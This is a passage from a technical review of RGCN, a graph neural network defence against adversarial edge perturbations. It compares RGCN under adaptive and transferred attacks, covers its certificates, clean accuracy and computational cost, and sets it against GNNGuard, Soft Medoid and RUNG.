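All seven defences look better than the GCN under both poisoning and evasion when the perturbations are transferred from the GCN. Under adaptive attacks, only GRAND still outperforms the GCN for poisoning, and only Soft-Median-GDC clearly outperforms it for evasion.

RGCN had only a small lead to begin with. When the attacker knows the defence, its lead of 0.03 under poisoning becomes a deficit of 0.01, and its lead of 0.07 under evasion shrinks to 0.01. Differences of 0.01 are too small to rank the two models, particularly after rounding. RGCN's score fell less than most, by 27% under poisoning and 21% under evasion, and it did not collapse as SVD-GCN did.

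The GCN's poisoning result also shows why these scores are upper bounds. An attack computed on ProGNN reduced the GCN to 0.10, below the 0.12 reached by attacking the GCN itself. With that attack included, RGCN would be 0.01 ahead of the GCN under poisoning instead of 0.01 behind. A stronger attack on either model could change the order again.

Results in the other settings are little more encouraging. Targeted attacks succeeded on nearly all targets within the maximum budget, so the models differed mainly in how many changes this took, and most defences did no better than the GCN or only marginally better. Mujkanovic and colleagues named only GRAND and the soft-median defence as keeping some robustness in certain settings. GRAND, for instance, did better on Citeseer than on Cora ML.

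### The same attack works on both models

The edges changed in the strongest attacks support the idea that attacking RGCN requires no special strategy. In global attacks, the average degree of the nodes involved was 1.98 for the GCN and 1.87 for RGCN. In targeted attacks, it was 4.26 for both. Attackers almost always added edges, with deletions making up about 0.1% of global changes for either model and 2% to 3% of targeted ones.

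Other defences forced the attacker to adapt more. The strongest attacks on SVD-GCN used nodes with an average degree of 19.9, and deletions made up 14% of the targeted changes against GNNGuard. These statistics do not include the variances, so an attacker could still be choosing low-variance neighbours when attacking RGCN. But the general plan would still be to attach false edges to poorly connected nodes.

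Poisoning perturbations from RGCN also transferred well to the other defences. They did more damage than those from the GCN to five of the six, with an average RAUC of 0.16 compared with 0.18. For GNNGuard, the RAUC was 0.20 instead of 0.26. Evasion perturbations from RGCN were slightly less harmful on average than those from the GCN.

Because such transfers often work, Mujkanovic and colleagues released their perturbed graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that loses its advantage on any of these graphs is not robust in the worst case, but passing the test is much weaker evidence that a defence is robust. For example, an adaptive attack almost completely defeats SVD-GCN, yet SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs designed to attack it.

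### How much does the attacker really need to know?

The usual objection to these results is that a real attacker is unlikely to know the model, its learned weights and all the data. Ngo and colleagues call full access a strong but often unrealistic assumption. Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that this makes transferred attacks relevant to security, but argue that a model that withstands a fully informed attacker is less likely to have undiscovered weaknesses.

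How much an attacker gains from knowing that RGCN is in use depends on the setting. Under poisoning, perturbations transferred from ProGNN reduce RGCN's score to 0.12, nearly as low as the 0.11 from an adaptive attack on RGCN itself, so the attacker does not need to know the defence. Under evasion, the most harmful transferred attack comes from the GCN and leaves RGCN at 0.28, well above the 0.22 from the adaptive attack, so keeping the model secret helps.

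But comparing RGCN with the GCN on perturbations generated against the GCN still puts the GCN at a disadvantage. Perturbations generated against a third model give a fairer comparison, because the attacker hasn't searched for weaknesses in either RGCN or the GCN. The published transfer results allow 12 such comparisons, with six source models in two settings. RGCN scored 0.01 to 0.04 higher than the GCN in 11 of them and 0.03 lower in the other, which used evasion perturbations from GRAND.

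This is some of the better evidence for RGCN, because its small lead holds across very different attacks. However, some of that lead may have little to do with resisting them. Perturbations from SVD-GCN barely harm either model, leaving both above 0.5, yet RGCN is still ahead by 0.02. The average lead is also about 0.02, so much of it could come from an advantage RGCN has before an attack does any real damage.

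### Were the settings fair?

The researchers retuned each defence to improve its results against the attacks in the study, which addresses the possible complaint that they attacked weak versions. A defender could not normally tune against those attacks in advance, so if anything, the retuning makes the defences look better than they would in use.

The comparison also sets a higher standard for RGCN, because the tuned GCN is more robust than the default one in most other papers. If better settings protect a simple GCN as well as Gaussian representations and variance-based weights do, there is little reason to add those components, even though a GCN tuned for robustness could reasonably be described as partly defended.

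The study's main limitation is its narrow range of data. Both graphs are small citation networks with high homophily, and the researchers found that a defence's value depends on the dataset. They also applied an adaptive attack to ogbn-arxiv, but most defences could not handle larger graphs. RGCN's largest wins under standard attacks came on Polblogs and Flickr, so an adaptive test there would be useful.

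### Later tests have turned to newer defences

The 2022 study seems to remain the main adaptive test of RGCN. Researchers have since mostly applied adaptive attacks to their own defences. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave a Metattack adversary with a 25% budget full knowledge of RGDM, their graph-diffusion defence. RGDM still did significantly better than SG-GSR, the existing defence on which it builds, but this result has no direct bearing on RGCN.

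Ngo and colleagues found only marginal differences between running PRBCD on a fixed stand-in model and running it on the defended models themselves. Mujkanovic and colleagues measured a 40% drop under adaptive attacks, but the two teams use the term differently. Ngo and colleagues ran the same general attack on a different model and explicitly left out attacks designed to circumvent a defence's central mechanism. They also studied targeted attacks of one to five edges.

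Ngo and colleagues found that a single edge change chosen with a GCN misled an undefended GCN on 32% of targets in Cora, but misled GNNGuard on only 8%. But in the earlier study, attacks designed for GNNGuard more than halved its global scores and left them below the GCN's. Whether an attack is designed for the defence should matter less for RGCN, since a general gradient attack already takes RGCN's variance-based weights into account.

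### What certificates can guarantee

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated budget can change a prediction, so it gives a lower bound on robustness. Abbahaddou notes that most graph defences are heuristic and have no such guarantee, which leaves them exposed to new attacks. RGCN's design provides no guarantee either, but randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier without relying on its internal design.

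Randomised smoothing makes many noisy copies of the graph by randomly adding and deleting edges, classifies each copy and takes a vote. A false edge can affect the vote only through the copies in which it survives. Suppose the noise deletes each existing edge with probability 0.6 and adds each missing edge with probability 0.001. If an attacker adds one edge, it survives in 40% of the copies, and in the worst case all of those copies vote for the wrong class.

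The other 60% have the same distribution as noisy copies of the clean graph that lack this edge. If the correct class won 98% of the votes before the attack, it is guaranteed about 98% of these, or 59% of all votes, and it still wins. If it won 80% before, it is guaranteed only 48% of all votes, which is less than half, so the method cannot certify the prediction. The certificate depends on how consistently a model classifies a node under random noise.

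Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, applied this method to RGCN. They gave all models 64 hidden units and 20 training labels per class, and averaged over three random seeds. Their main measure, accumulated certificates, adds up the share of nodes that are both correct and certified at each combination of added and deleted edges:

$$AC = -R(0,0)+\sum_{r_a,\,r_d}R(r_a,r_d)$$

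R(r_a, r_d) is the share of nodes that rem
ains certifiably correct when an attacker may add r_a edges and delete r_d edges. Subtracting R(0,0) removes the smoothed model's ordinary accuracy from the total. The certifiable radius is the number of changes a correctly classified node can provably withstand.

| Measure | Cora ML, GCN | Cora ML, RGCN | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, RGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
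| Accumulated, additions and deletions | 1.84 | 1.46 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| Accumulated, additions only | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Accumulated, deletions only | 4.42 | 3.99 | 3.88 | 3.89 |
| Average radius, additions | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Average radius, deletions | 5.37 | 5.03 | 5.48 | 5.44 |

RGCN has weaker certificates than the GCN on every measure except one, where the two almost tie. On the main measure, RGCN scores 21% lower on Cora ML and 10% lower on Citeseer. Part of the gap on Cora ML comes from RGCN's lower accuracy, because a misclassified node cannot count as certifiably correct. But RGCN also has lower average radii, which cover only correctly classified nodes.

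The results for added edges matter most because attackers rarely delete edges. RGCN's accumulated score of 0.12 means that at most 12% of nodes in Cora ML are certifiably correct after any one edge is added, compared with at most 21% for the GCN. With the same certification technique, the most robust version of the model that Geisler and colleagues proposed scored 5.60 on the main measure for Cora ML, more than three times RGCN's score.

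RGCN's own output noise may explain part of its poor result. If the model keeps sampling after training, its votes vary for reasons unrelated to the graph, and this can shrink the majority that a certificate needs. Repeating the experiment with predictions from the mean class scores would test this explanation.

A model with a weak certificate may still be hard to attack, because its true robustness may be well above the certified lower bound. The guarantee also applies to the vote over noisy graphs, not to RGCN's prediction on a single graph. The certificates and the adaptive attacks therefore do not give lower and upper bounds on exactly the same quantity, though neither shows a clear advantage for RGCN over the GCN. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, describes current certificates as limited to restricted kinds of attack and modest budgets.

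## What does RGCN cost on clean data?

On clean data, RGCN is usually about as accurate as a GCN. In eight of nine published comparisons, its accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the GCN's, higher in four and lower in four. In the ninth, on Flickr, it was 16.6 points lower. In one set of measurements, RGCN also took four times as long to train as a GCN and used six times as much memory. It has two more settings to tune.

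### Clean accuracy in two studies

The 2019 rows in the table come from Zhu and colleagues and the 2026 rows from Jia and colleagues. Accuracies are in per cent, with the spread where reported.

| Year | Dataset | GCN | RGCN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cora | 81.5 ± 0.5 | 82.8 ± 0.6 | +1.3 |
| 2019 | Citeseer | 70.9 ± 0.5 | 71.2 ± 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 2019 | Pubmed | 79.0 ± 0.3 | 79.1 ± 0.3 | +0.1 |
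| 2026 | Polblogs | 95.7 ± 0.8 | 95.3 ± 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 2026 | Cora | 83.7 ± 0.6 | 82.9 ± 1.0 | −0.8 |
| 2026 | Citeseer | 72.5 ± 0.6 | 72.0 ± 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 2026 | Pubmed | 85.7 ± 0.1 | 84.7 ± 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 2026 | ogbn-arxiv | 67.5 | 68.1 | +0.5 |
| 2026 | Flickr | 56.2 ± 0.8 | 39.6 ± 0.7 | −16.6 |

The 2019 figures are averages of ten runs, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.25 points on Cora, 0.22 on Citeseer and 0.13 on Pubmed. Only the lead on Cora is clearly larger than its standard error. But all ten runs used the same 1,000 test papers, so that lead amounts to 13 papers, and a different split could shrink it. GAT scored 83.0% on Cora and 72.5% on Citeseer, both higher than RGCN.

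In the 2026 results, RGCN trailed the GCN on five of six graphs. On Polblogs, Cora and Citeseer, the gap is smaller than the spread of at least one of the two models. On Pubmed, it is many times larger than the stated spreads, but those may measure something other than variation between runs. In the same table, the defence GNNGuard has a spread of 0.03 points on the nodes in Cora that Nettack targeted. If there were 83 targets, as the scores suggest, each is worth 1.2 points, and the smallest possible nonzero spread over ten runs would be almost 0.4.

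The studies differ on whether RGCN is ahead or behind on clean data, which is more interesting than the size of the gaps. RGCN was ahead on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed with 20 labels per class, but behind on all three when, apparently, 10% of the nodes had labels. This fits the earlier suggestion that RGCN's noise and penalties mainly prevent overfitting.

### The loss on Flickr

RGCN had the lowest clean accuracy on Flickr of the 11 models that Jia and colleagues tested, but its accuracy rose by almost 23 points after random edge changes.

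Random edge changes raised the accuracy of 10 of the 11 models, by 6.6 points for the GCN and 13.0 for GAT, so the cause cannot lie in RGCN alone. Higher homophily does not explain the gains, because random deletions leave the share of same-class edges roughly unchanged and random additions lower it. With nine classes of equal size, only about one random pair in nine would share a class, compared with about one real edge in five.

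If the reported spread of 0.7 measures variation between runs, RGCN failed consistently on the clean graph. A difference in settings would then be a more likely explanation than unstable training. The result is a warning that RGCN can fail badly on a dense graph with low homophily, but it is a poor estimate of how much performance RGCN usually loses on clean data.

### Where could the accuracy go?

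On a clean graph, every message that the variance-based weights suppress comes from a genuine neighbour. For example, a paper may cite work in its own field that uses unusual vocabulary. At γ = 1, if that work has a variance of 1 and ordinary neighbours have a variance of 0.1, its message counts for about two-fifths as much as theirs. Suppression can also help, because about a fifth of Cora's genuine edges join papers from different classes. The γ experiment described earlier suggests that moderate weighting is not what lowers accuracy on Cora.

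Using half the hidden units for variances could also reduce accuracy, but the remaining 16 means are probably enough for a small citation network, since Mujkanovic and colleagues use 16 hidden units by default for the GCN in their experiments. Having too few would matter more with many classes, but RGCN was slightly more accurate than the GCN on ogbn-arxiv, which has 40 classes.

The random sampling of class scores is a more likely cause of small losses. Suppose a node has two possible classes whose mean scores differ by m, and each score has variance v. Sampling reverses their order with probability

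$$p = \Phi\Big(-\frac{m}{\sqrt{2v}}\Big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Some reversals turn a wrong prediction into a right one. If the mean scores alone would give an accuracy of a, and every node has the same p, the accuracy after sampling is

$$a(1-p) + (1-a)p = a - (2a-1)p$$

With m = 1 and v = 0.1, as in the earlier example, p is 1.3%. An accuracy of 83% then falls by about 0.8 points, which is similar to the gaps on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed in 2026. The loss would be slightly larger with more than two classes, because a random change is less likely to produce the right class.

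Sampling noise should reduce accuracy mainly on poorly connected nodes, because the released code aggregates once more just before sampling, and averaging over more neighbours reduces the variance. If all nodes have the same degree and each weighted message has a variance of 0.5, the variance of a class score is 0.5/d̃. Sampling then reverses a gap of 1 between two class scores 7.9% of the time for nodes with one neighbour, 1.3% for nodes with four, and practically never for nodes with 63, the average on Flickr. Sampling noise could therefore explain a small loss of accuracy on Cora but not the large one on Flickr.

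### Graphs with low homophily

Flickr is the only low-homophily graph with a clean score in the table, and there is little other evidence. *Towards Robust Graph Structural Learning Beyond Homophily via Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (2024) tested RGCN on Chameleon, Squirrel and Crocodile, three networks of Wikipedia articles in which many edges join articles of different classes. The researchers plotted the results as curves, so exact values for RGCN are not available. Their own model, NSPGNN, beat every other defence by a wide margin on all three graphs. They used the GreatX version of RGCN, so the curves may not represent the published model.

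According to the same paper, defences that delete edges between dissimilar nodes do badly on such graphs because genuine edges often join dissimilar nodes too. After Metattack and min-max attacks on Chameleon, the false and genuine edges had similar distributions of feature similarity, but they differed in the similarity between the averaged features of each node's neighbours.

RGCN does not delete edges or compare features, so this criticism does not apply to it directly. But it has a related weakness, because false edges between different communities do not stand out when most genuine edges also connect different communities. RGCN's first-layer variances also depend on node features, which carried little information about the attack on Chameleon.

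*EvenNet* (2022) explains that most attack studies avoid these graphs because graph neural networks already perform badly on them. After a min-max attack that changed 20% of the edges in Squirrel, a GCN scored 31.2% and a network that ignored the edges scored 30.3%. When the edges help this little, a defence loses almost no accuracy by ignoring them.

Attack success rates can fail to show this kind of loss. Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard removed every edge of Chameleon, after which all their attacks failed completely. Their benchmark counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the score looks perfect no matter how much accuracy the model loses without the edges.

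### Time and memory

Jia and colleagues measured the computing resources needed for 200 training epochs on Pubmed, including any preparation of the graph. Metattack had changed 10% of the edges in their copy of the dataset, which should make little difference to the resources needed.

| Model | Time (seconds) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.30 | 1,484 |
| GAT | 6.51 | 5,645 |
| **RGCN** | **9.56** | **8,950** |
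| GNNGuard | 415 | 9,689 |
| Pro-GNN | 7,340 | 17,518 |

RGCN took 4.2 times as long to train as the GCN and used 6.0 times as much memory. The extra seven seconds hardly matter for one model, but they add up in a search for good settings. Training 500 models would take about 80 minutes with RGCN and 19 with a GCN.

The memory figures seem to reflect the software more than the method. A full adjacency matrix for Pubmed's 19,717 nodes has about 389 million entries, almost all of them zero. At four bytes per entry, it takes 1,483 MB (with a megabyte as 2²⁰ bytes). GCN's total memory use is almost exactly the size of one such matrix, and RGCN's is about six times that size. RGCN needs only two normalised matrices, one for the means and one for the variances, and storing just their nonzero entries would take less than 5 MB. An implementation that stored them this way could avoid most of the extra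 memory and probably some of the extra time.

RGCN can also handle larger graphs. Jia and colleagues trained it on ogbn-arxiv, where Pro-GNN ran out of memory. A single full matrix for that graph would take about 115 GB, so they presumably stored only its nonzero entries.

### Settings that need tuning

Tuning a GCN already involves choosing a hidden size, a dropout rate and an L2 penalty. RGCN adds two more settings, γ and the weight β₁ of the KL penalty. Trying every combination of three values for each of these two means training nine times as many models. Each model takes 4.2 times as long to train, so the search takes about 38 times as long.

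Zhu and colleagues varied each of the two penalty weights from 0 to 0.001 on clean Cora. Accuracy was highest at intermediate values and fell when either weight was too large. They plotted the results on an axis from 78% to 85%, so accuracy varied by less than seven points, but that variation could still exceed RGCN's 1.3-point lead over the GCN.

The chosen value of β₁ may not suit a different split, because the KL penalty is a sum over all nodes and the classification loss is a sum over only the labelled ones. With 20 labels per class, Cora has 19 nodes per labelled node and Pubmed has 329. With 10% of nodes labelled, both graphs have ten. Moving from the first split to the second therefore weakens the KL penalty relative to the classification loss by a factor of about two on Cora and 33 on Pubmed. Code that averages the classification loss would behave differently, which is another reason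 to retune β₁ for each implementation.

Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned both models before attacking them, using a single random split:

| Setting | GCN, default | GCN, retuned | RGCN, default | RGCN, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden size | 16 | 64 | 16 | 32 |
| Dropout | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| L2 penalty | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| KL penalty (β₁) | | | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| γ | | | 1 | 1 |

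Retuning almost always improved both clean accuracy and robustness. For RGCN, the researchers doubled the hidden size, turned dropout off and made the L2 penalty 20 times stronger, but left γ and β₁ unchanged. RGCN's improvement therefore came from settings that a GCN also has. The researchers did not search every combination, so a different γ might have improved the results further.

Accuracy on a clean validation set does not directly measure how well a given γ resists attacks. If a small γ gives the best clean accuracy, ordinary tuning will select it even when a larger one would protect the model better. Choosing γ for robustness requires simulating attacks on the validation nodes, which takes more computation and may fit the model to those particular attacks.

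### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and robustness?

Mujkanovic and colleagues found no sign of a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Among the models they attacked on Cora ML, those with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust to global attacks. They contrast this with image recognition, where earlier research had found that robustness can reduce accuracy, and add that a trade-off might still appear with stronger graph defences.

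Part of their result follows from how they measured robustness. The relative area under the curve starts from a model's clean accuracy, so a more accurate model has an advantage before any edges change. In the earlier invented example, a model that started at 83% instead of 85% would have 19% less area even if each false edge lowered its accuracy by the same amount. The researchers also tuned the models for accuracy and robustness together, which tends to exclude settings that sacrifice one for the other.

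The 2026 results on Cora, however, show no clear correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under Metattack. Across the 11 models of Jia and colleagues, the rank correlation is −0.1, or −0.3 without their own filter, KCES, and with so few models neither figure is distinguishable from zero. But the three defences that lost the most clean accuracy, GNN-SVD, GNNGuard and AirGNN, scored 3.5 to 5.5 points below the GCN on clean data and 9 to 18 points above it under attack. That looks like a trade-off, although these were transferred attacks, and the adaptive attacks described earlier removed the advantage of GNNGuard and of the SVD defence.

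Ngo and colleagues found that tuning undefended models for clean validation accuracy, instead of using fixed settings, generally made them more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer but sometimes made them more robust on Pubmed. This is compatible with Mujkanovic and colleagues' gains on both measures, because settings can improve on the defaults for both without being the best possible for either.

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) also reports a training procedure that increased both accuracy and the number of nodes with a guaranteed prediction. KCES, too, was more accurate than the GCN on all six clean graphs. A defence therefore does not have to reduce accuracy, at least at the levels of robustness researchers have reached so far.

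In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) add a theoretical argument that changing edges can change a node's true class. They study this in synthetic graphs where the classes determine how likely each edge and feature is, so the best possible prediction is known.

For example, suppose edges within a class are four times as likely as edges between classes. A paper has two neighbours in class P, and its words favour P by ten to one. If an attacker adds three neighbours from class Q, the odds still favour P, by 10 × 4²/4³ = 2.5 to one. A fourth lowers the odds to 0.625 to one, so Q becomes the better prediction. The largest budget in the targeted attacks of Mujkanovic and colleagues, twice the paper's degree, would allow all four false edges.

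Most studies would count a model as robust if it still predicts P after the fourth edge. Gosch and colleagues call this behaviour over-robustness, and they found it in every graph neural network they assessed. They prove that robustness does not conflict with accuracy when a model classifies a newly added node, if robustness means keeping a prediction only while the evidence still supports it. In their experiments, using the training graph's known labels at prediction time reduced over-robustness and improved both test accuracy and resistance to attack.

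The proof shows that the two goals are compatible, but it doesn't show that any particular defence achieves both. It also covers nodes that join the graph after training, whereas in most tests of RGCN the test nodes are already in the graph during training.

RGCN itself shows little sign of trading accuracy for robustness. On the three citation networks, it beat the GCN in 2019 and trailed it in 2026, in both cases on clean graphs as well as under global attacks. Since the 2019 lead was already present on clean data, the variance-based weights are not needed to explain it.

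Polblogs comes closest to a real trade-off. RGCN lost 0.4 points there on the clean graph and gained 12.0 under min-max. If an attack has probability q, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss when

$$q > \frac{0.4}{0.4+12.0} \approx 3\%$$

so even a small risk of that attack would justify the cost. Under Metattack, RGCN trailed the GCN on Polblogs by 0.4 points as well, and no value of q would make it worthwhile.

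## How do other ways of down-weighting neighbours compare?

RGCN weights a neighbour by that neighbour's variance alone. Other defences use evidence such as how similar the two nodes joined by an edge are, or how far one message lies from the others a node receives. Several of them beat RGCN by a wide margin under standard attacks. The best known, GNNGuard, was more accurate than RGCN in all 20 comparisons in one recent study, although adaptive attacks reduced its accuracy below a GCN's.

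### GNNGuard: similarity between the two ends

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, start from earlier findings that the most damaging attacks connect nodes with different features and labels. In each layer, GNNGuard measures the cosine similarity between the vectors of a node u and its neighbour v:

$$s_{uv}=\frac{h_u\cdot h_v}{\|h_u\|\,\|h_v\|}$$

Two papers with no words in common have a similarity of 0 in the first layer, and two papers with identical words have a similarity of 1. GNNGuard then turns the similarities into weights:

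$$\alpha_{uv}=\frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w}s_{uw}}\cdot\frac{n_u}{n_u+1},\qquad \alpha_{uu}=\frac{1}{n_u+1}$$

The sum runs over u's neighbours, and n_u is the number of them with nonzero similarity. These weights add up to one, so the weight a suspicious neighbour loses goes to the other neighbours, whereas in RGCN it is not redistributed.

GNNGuard can also delete edges. A small learned function combines α_uv and α_vu into a score, and GNNGuard sets the edge's weight to zero if the score is below a threshold. Deleting many edges in one layer could make training unstable, so each layer mixes its new weights with those of the previous layer, in a proportion that the model learns.

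The method assumes that genuine neighbours have similar features, so it will not down-weight a false edge to a paper with similar words but a different class. It is also less reliable in later layers, because the target's own vector already contains messages from its false neighbours.

For graphs where connected nodes have different features, Zhang and Zitnik propose comparing the nodes' structural roles instead. They describe GNNGuard as the first successful defence on such graphs. They report its overall advantage as 15.3% "on average" in their abstract but "up to" 15.3% in their introduction.

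### Soft Medoid and Soft Median: distance from the centre

Geisler and colleagues' robust aggregation, whose certificates appeared earlier, compares the messages with each other. The medoid of a set of points is the member with the smallest total distance to all the others. Choosing one member outright would discard most of the information, so the Soft Medoid takes a weighted average in which central messages count most:

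$$w_j=\frac{\exp\big(-\tfrac1T\sum_k\|h_j-h_k\|\big)}{\sum_i\exp\big(-\tfrac1T\sum_k\|h_i-h_k\|\big)}$$

As the temperature T approaches zero, the result approaches the medoid, and as T grows, it approaches the ordinary mean. Geisler and colleagues also include the GCN's edge weights, which the formula above leaves out.

The Soft Medoid needs the distance between every pair of messages, which means 2,016 distances for a node with 64 messages. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* introduced the Soft Median, a version that requires less computation. It finds the median m of the messages in each dimension and weights message j in proportion to exp(−‖h_j − m‖/(T√d)), where d is the number of dimensions. The same node then needs only 64 distances, one from each message to m.

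Both rules assume that most of a node's messages are genuine. The breakdown point expresses this limit. It is the smallest share of the n inputs that an attacker must replace to move the result arbitrarily far:

$$\varepsilon^*=\min\Big\{\frac mn:\ \sup_{\tilde H_m}\|t(H)-t(\tilde H_m)\|=\infty\Big\}$$

Here t is the aggregation rule, H is the set of genuine messages, and H̃_m is H with m messages replaced. An attacker needs to replace only one message if t is a mean, but about half of them if t is the Soft Medoid, which is the best any reasonable estimate of a centre can achieve.

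For example, if four genuine messages are +1 and two false ones are −100, the mean is −32.7, while the Soft Medoid with T = 1 gives +1.0. RGCN would give −3.9 even if the false messages had a variance of 2 and the genuine ones 0.1, because its weights don't depend on the means.

A high breakdown point is less useful against structural perturbations than this example suggests. An attacker who can only add edges has to use the messages of existing nodes, and these are rarely extreme. The attacker also needs to move the result only far enough to cross the boundary between two classes.

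Nodes with few connections are a particular problem. A paper with three citations aggregates four genuine messages, including its own, so four false edges are enough to reach the breakdown point. The adaptive targeted attacks described earlier allowed up to six false edges on such a paper. Geisler and colleagues' strongest models first apply graph diffusion, which connects each node to more distant nodes and so gives the robust average more messages.

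### RUNG: a penalty that stops growing

RUNG, which Hou and three co-authors presented in 2024, treats aggregation as an optimisation problem. It looks for a value that is close to both the node's own features and its neighbours' values, but limits how much a distant neighbour can contribute. Ignoring degrees and holding the neighbours' values fixed, the result for node v in one dimension minimises

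$$\sum_j\rho\big(|f-x_j|\big)+\lambda\,(f-x_v)^2$$

where x_v is the node's own value, x_j are its neighbours' values and λ sets the importance of the node's own value. The function ρ is the minimax concave penalty:

$$\rho(y)=\begin{cases}y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\tau}&\text{if }y<\tau\\[4pt]\dfrac{\tau}{2}&\text{if }y\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

The slope of ρ is the strength with which a neighbour pulls the result towards itself. With the squared distance behind an ordinary mean, the pull increases with distance. With the absolute distance, it is the same at every distance. With RUNG's penalty, the pull is 1 − y/τ, which falls to zero at the cutoff τ. The weight on a neighbour is therefore proportional to

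$$w_j=\max\Big(\frac1{y_j}-\frac1\tau,\;0\Big)$$

where y_j is its distance from the current result. RUNG recalculates the weights and the result in turn until they settle.

The cutoff removes a bias that the absolute distance leaves. Suppose a node's own value is 1.0, its three genuine neighbours have values of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, and an attacker adds two false neighbours at −1. Without the attack, all three penalties give 1.0. With the attack and λ = 1, the squared distance gives 0.33 and the absolute distance gives 0.6, because the false neighbours still pull the result to one side of the genuine group. RUNG with τ = 1.5 still gives 1.0.

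Like GNNGuard, RUNG assumes that genuine neighbours resemble each other. It fails if false neighbours lie within the cutoff, and it discards genuine neighbours that lie beyond it.

### Uncertainty-based relatives of RGCN

UAG, the method of Feng and colleagues described earlier, is the closest relative. Its weights have the same general form as RGCN's,

$$w_j\propto\exp(-c\,U_j)$$

but U_j is UAG's own estimate of uncertainty, not a learned variance. UAG assumes that attacked neighbourhoods produce uncertain predictions. A confident paper from the wrong class would therefore keep most of its influence, as it does in RGCN.

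In *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks*, Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2021) train a second network, which uses only node features, to copy a GNN's predictions. They down-weight the predictions that the GNN is uncertain about, rather than down-weighting neighbours. The second network makes the final predictions, so changing edges after training has no effect on them. In a citation network, this also means that a new paper's citations cannot help classify it. A poisoning attack can still mislead the second network if the GNN is confidently wrong.

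### The six messages again

In the earlier example, a target receives four genuine messages of +1, including its own, and two false ones of −1. The next table also includes the reverse case, with two genuine messages (the target's own and one neighbour's) and four false ones. A positive result means the target keeps its correct class.

| Rule | Four genuine, two false | Two genuine, four false |
|---|---|---|
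| GCN | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| RGCN, false variance 2 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| RGCN, false variance 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.24 |
| GNNGuard, false neighbours less similar | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| GNNGuard, all neighbours equally similar | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Soft Medoid, T = 1 | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| Soft Median, T = 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| RUNG, τ = 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RUNG, τ = 4 | 1.00 | −0.33 |

For RGCN, genuine messages have a variance of 0.1 and γ is 1. In the first GNNGuard row, genuine neighbours have a similarity of 0.4 to the target, false neighbours have a similarity of 0.1, and GNNGuard deletes no edges. RUNG uses λ = 1.

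The Soft Medoid and Soft Median suppress false messages well when these are a minority, and they need no information about features or variances. But when false messages are the majority, they suppress the genuine ones and give a worse result than the GCN. The temperature also has to suit the scale of the messages. At T = 10, the Soft Medoid's result in the first column drops from 0.98 to 0.50.

GNNGuard and RUNG can withstand a majority of false neighbours because they compare each neighbour with the target. That protection depends on the target's own features, so a paper with misleading words could lose the genuine neighbours that would have corrected its classification. GNNGuard also becomes worse than a GCN if the attacker finds false neighbours that resemble the target more than the genuine ones do. With similarities of 0.5 for false neighbours and 0.3 for genuine ones, its result in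 the first column would be 0.12.

RGCN can also keep the correct class when most of a node's neighbours are false, but only if the false neighbours have high variances, and the evidence that they do is weak.

### A large benchmark with tuned models

Ngo and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of these methods. They ran 453,461 experiments on six datasets, with seven attacks and nine defences. More than three-quarters of these runs (354,501) were for tuning the models. They used five random splits of each dataset except ogbn-arxiv and evaluated the tuned models three times on each split. For every evaluation they chose 50 correctly classified targets, ten from each of the five groups described earlier. Attackers could change one to five edges per target.

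The next table shows the percentage of targets misclassified after one edge change, averaged over the seven attacks. Lower numbers mean a stronger defence. The first number in each cell is for evasion and the second for poisoning.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 26.7 / 29.4 | 25.4 / 29.9 | 30.6 / 30.3 | 38.9 / 41.6 | 36.9 / 43.8 |
| **RGCN** | **26.8 / 30.2** | **22.0 / 27.2** | **31.4 / 31.2** | **26.3 / 33.7** | **25.0 / 31.6** |
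| GNNGuard | 7.4 / 8.2 | 3.9 / 4.5 | 3.8 / 5.1 | 31.4 / 31.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| GRAND | 16.3 / 20.8 | 20.5 / 23.5 | 20.4 / 20.6 | 4.4 / 9.5 | 2.3 / 4.8 |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5 / 25.7 | 21.3 / 27.3 | 22.2 / 21.2 | 15.6 / 25.1 | 13.0 / 22.9 |
| RUNG | 18.6 / 18.8 | 18.6 / 19.0 | too slow | 1.7 / 13.6 | 1.3 / 12.3 |

GRAND trains on randomly altered copies of the data and rewards consistent predictions. ElasticGNN combines absolute and squared penalties on the differences between neighbours. The sixth dataset, ogbn-arxiv, is missing because the researchers tested only undefended models on it.

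GNNGuard was the best defence on the three citation networks, with average misclassification of 5.0% under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning. With five changes per target, its average over both settings rose to 17.6%, compared with 33.2% for RUNG and 55.6% for RGCN.

Ngo and colleagues call RGCN the weakest defence on these graphs. On Cora and Pubmed it did no better than the undefended GCN, and on Citeseer it reduced misclassification by about three points. When Nettack poisoned five edges per target, the largest budget, RGCN's misclassification was only 0.8 to 2.3 points below the GCN's on the three networks.

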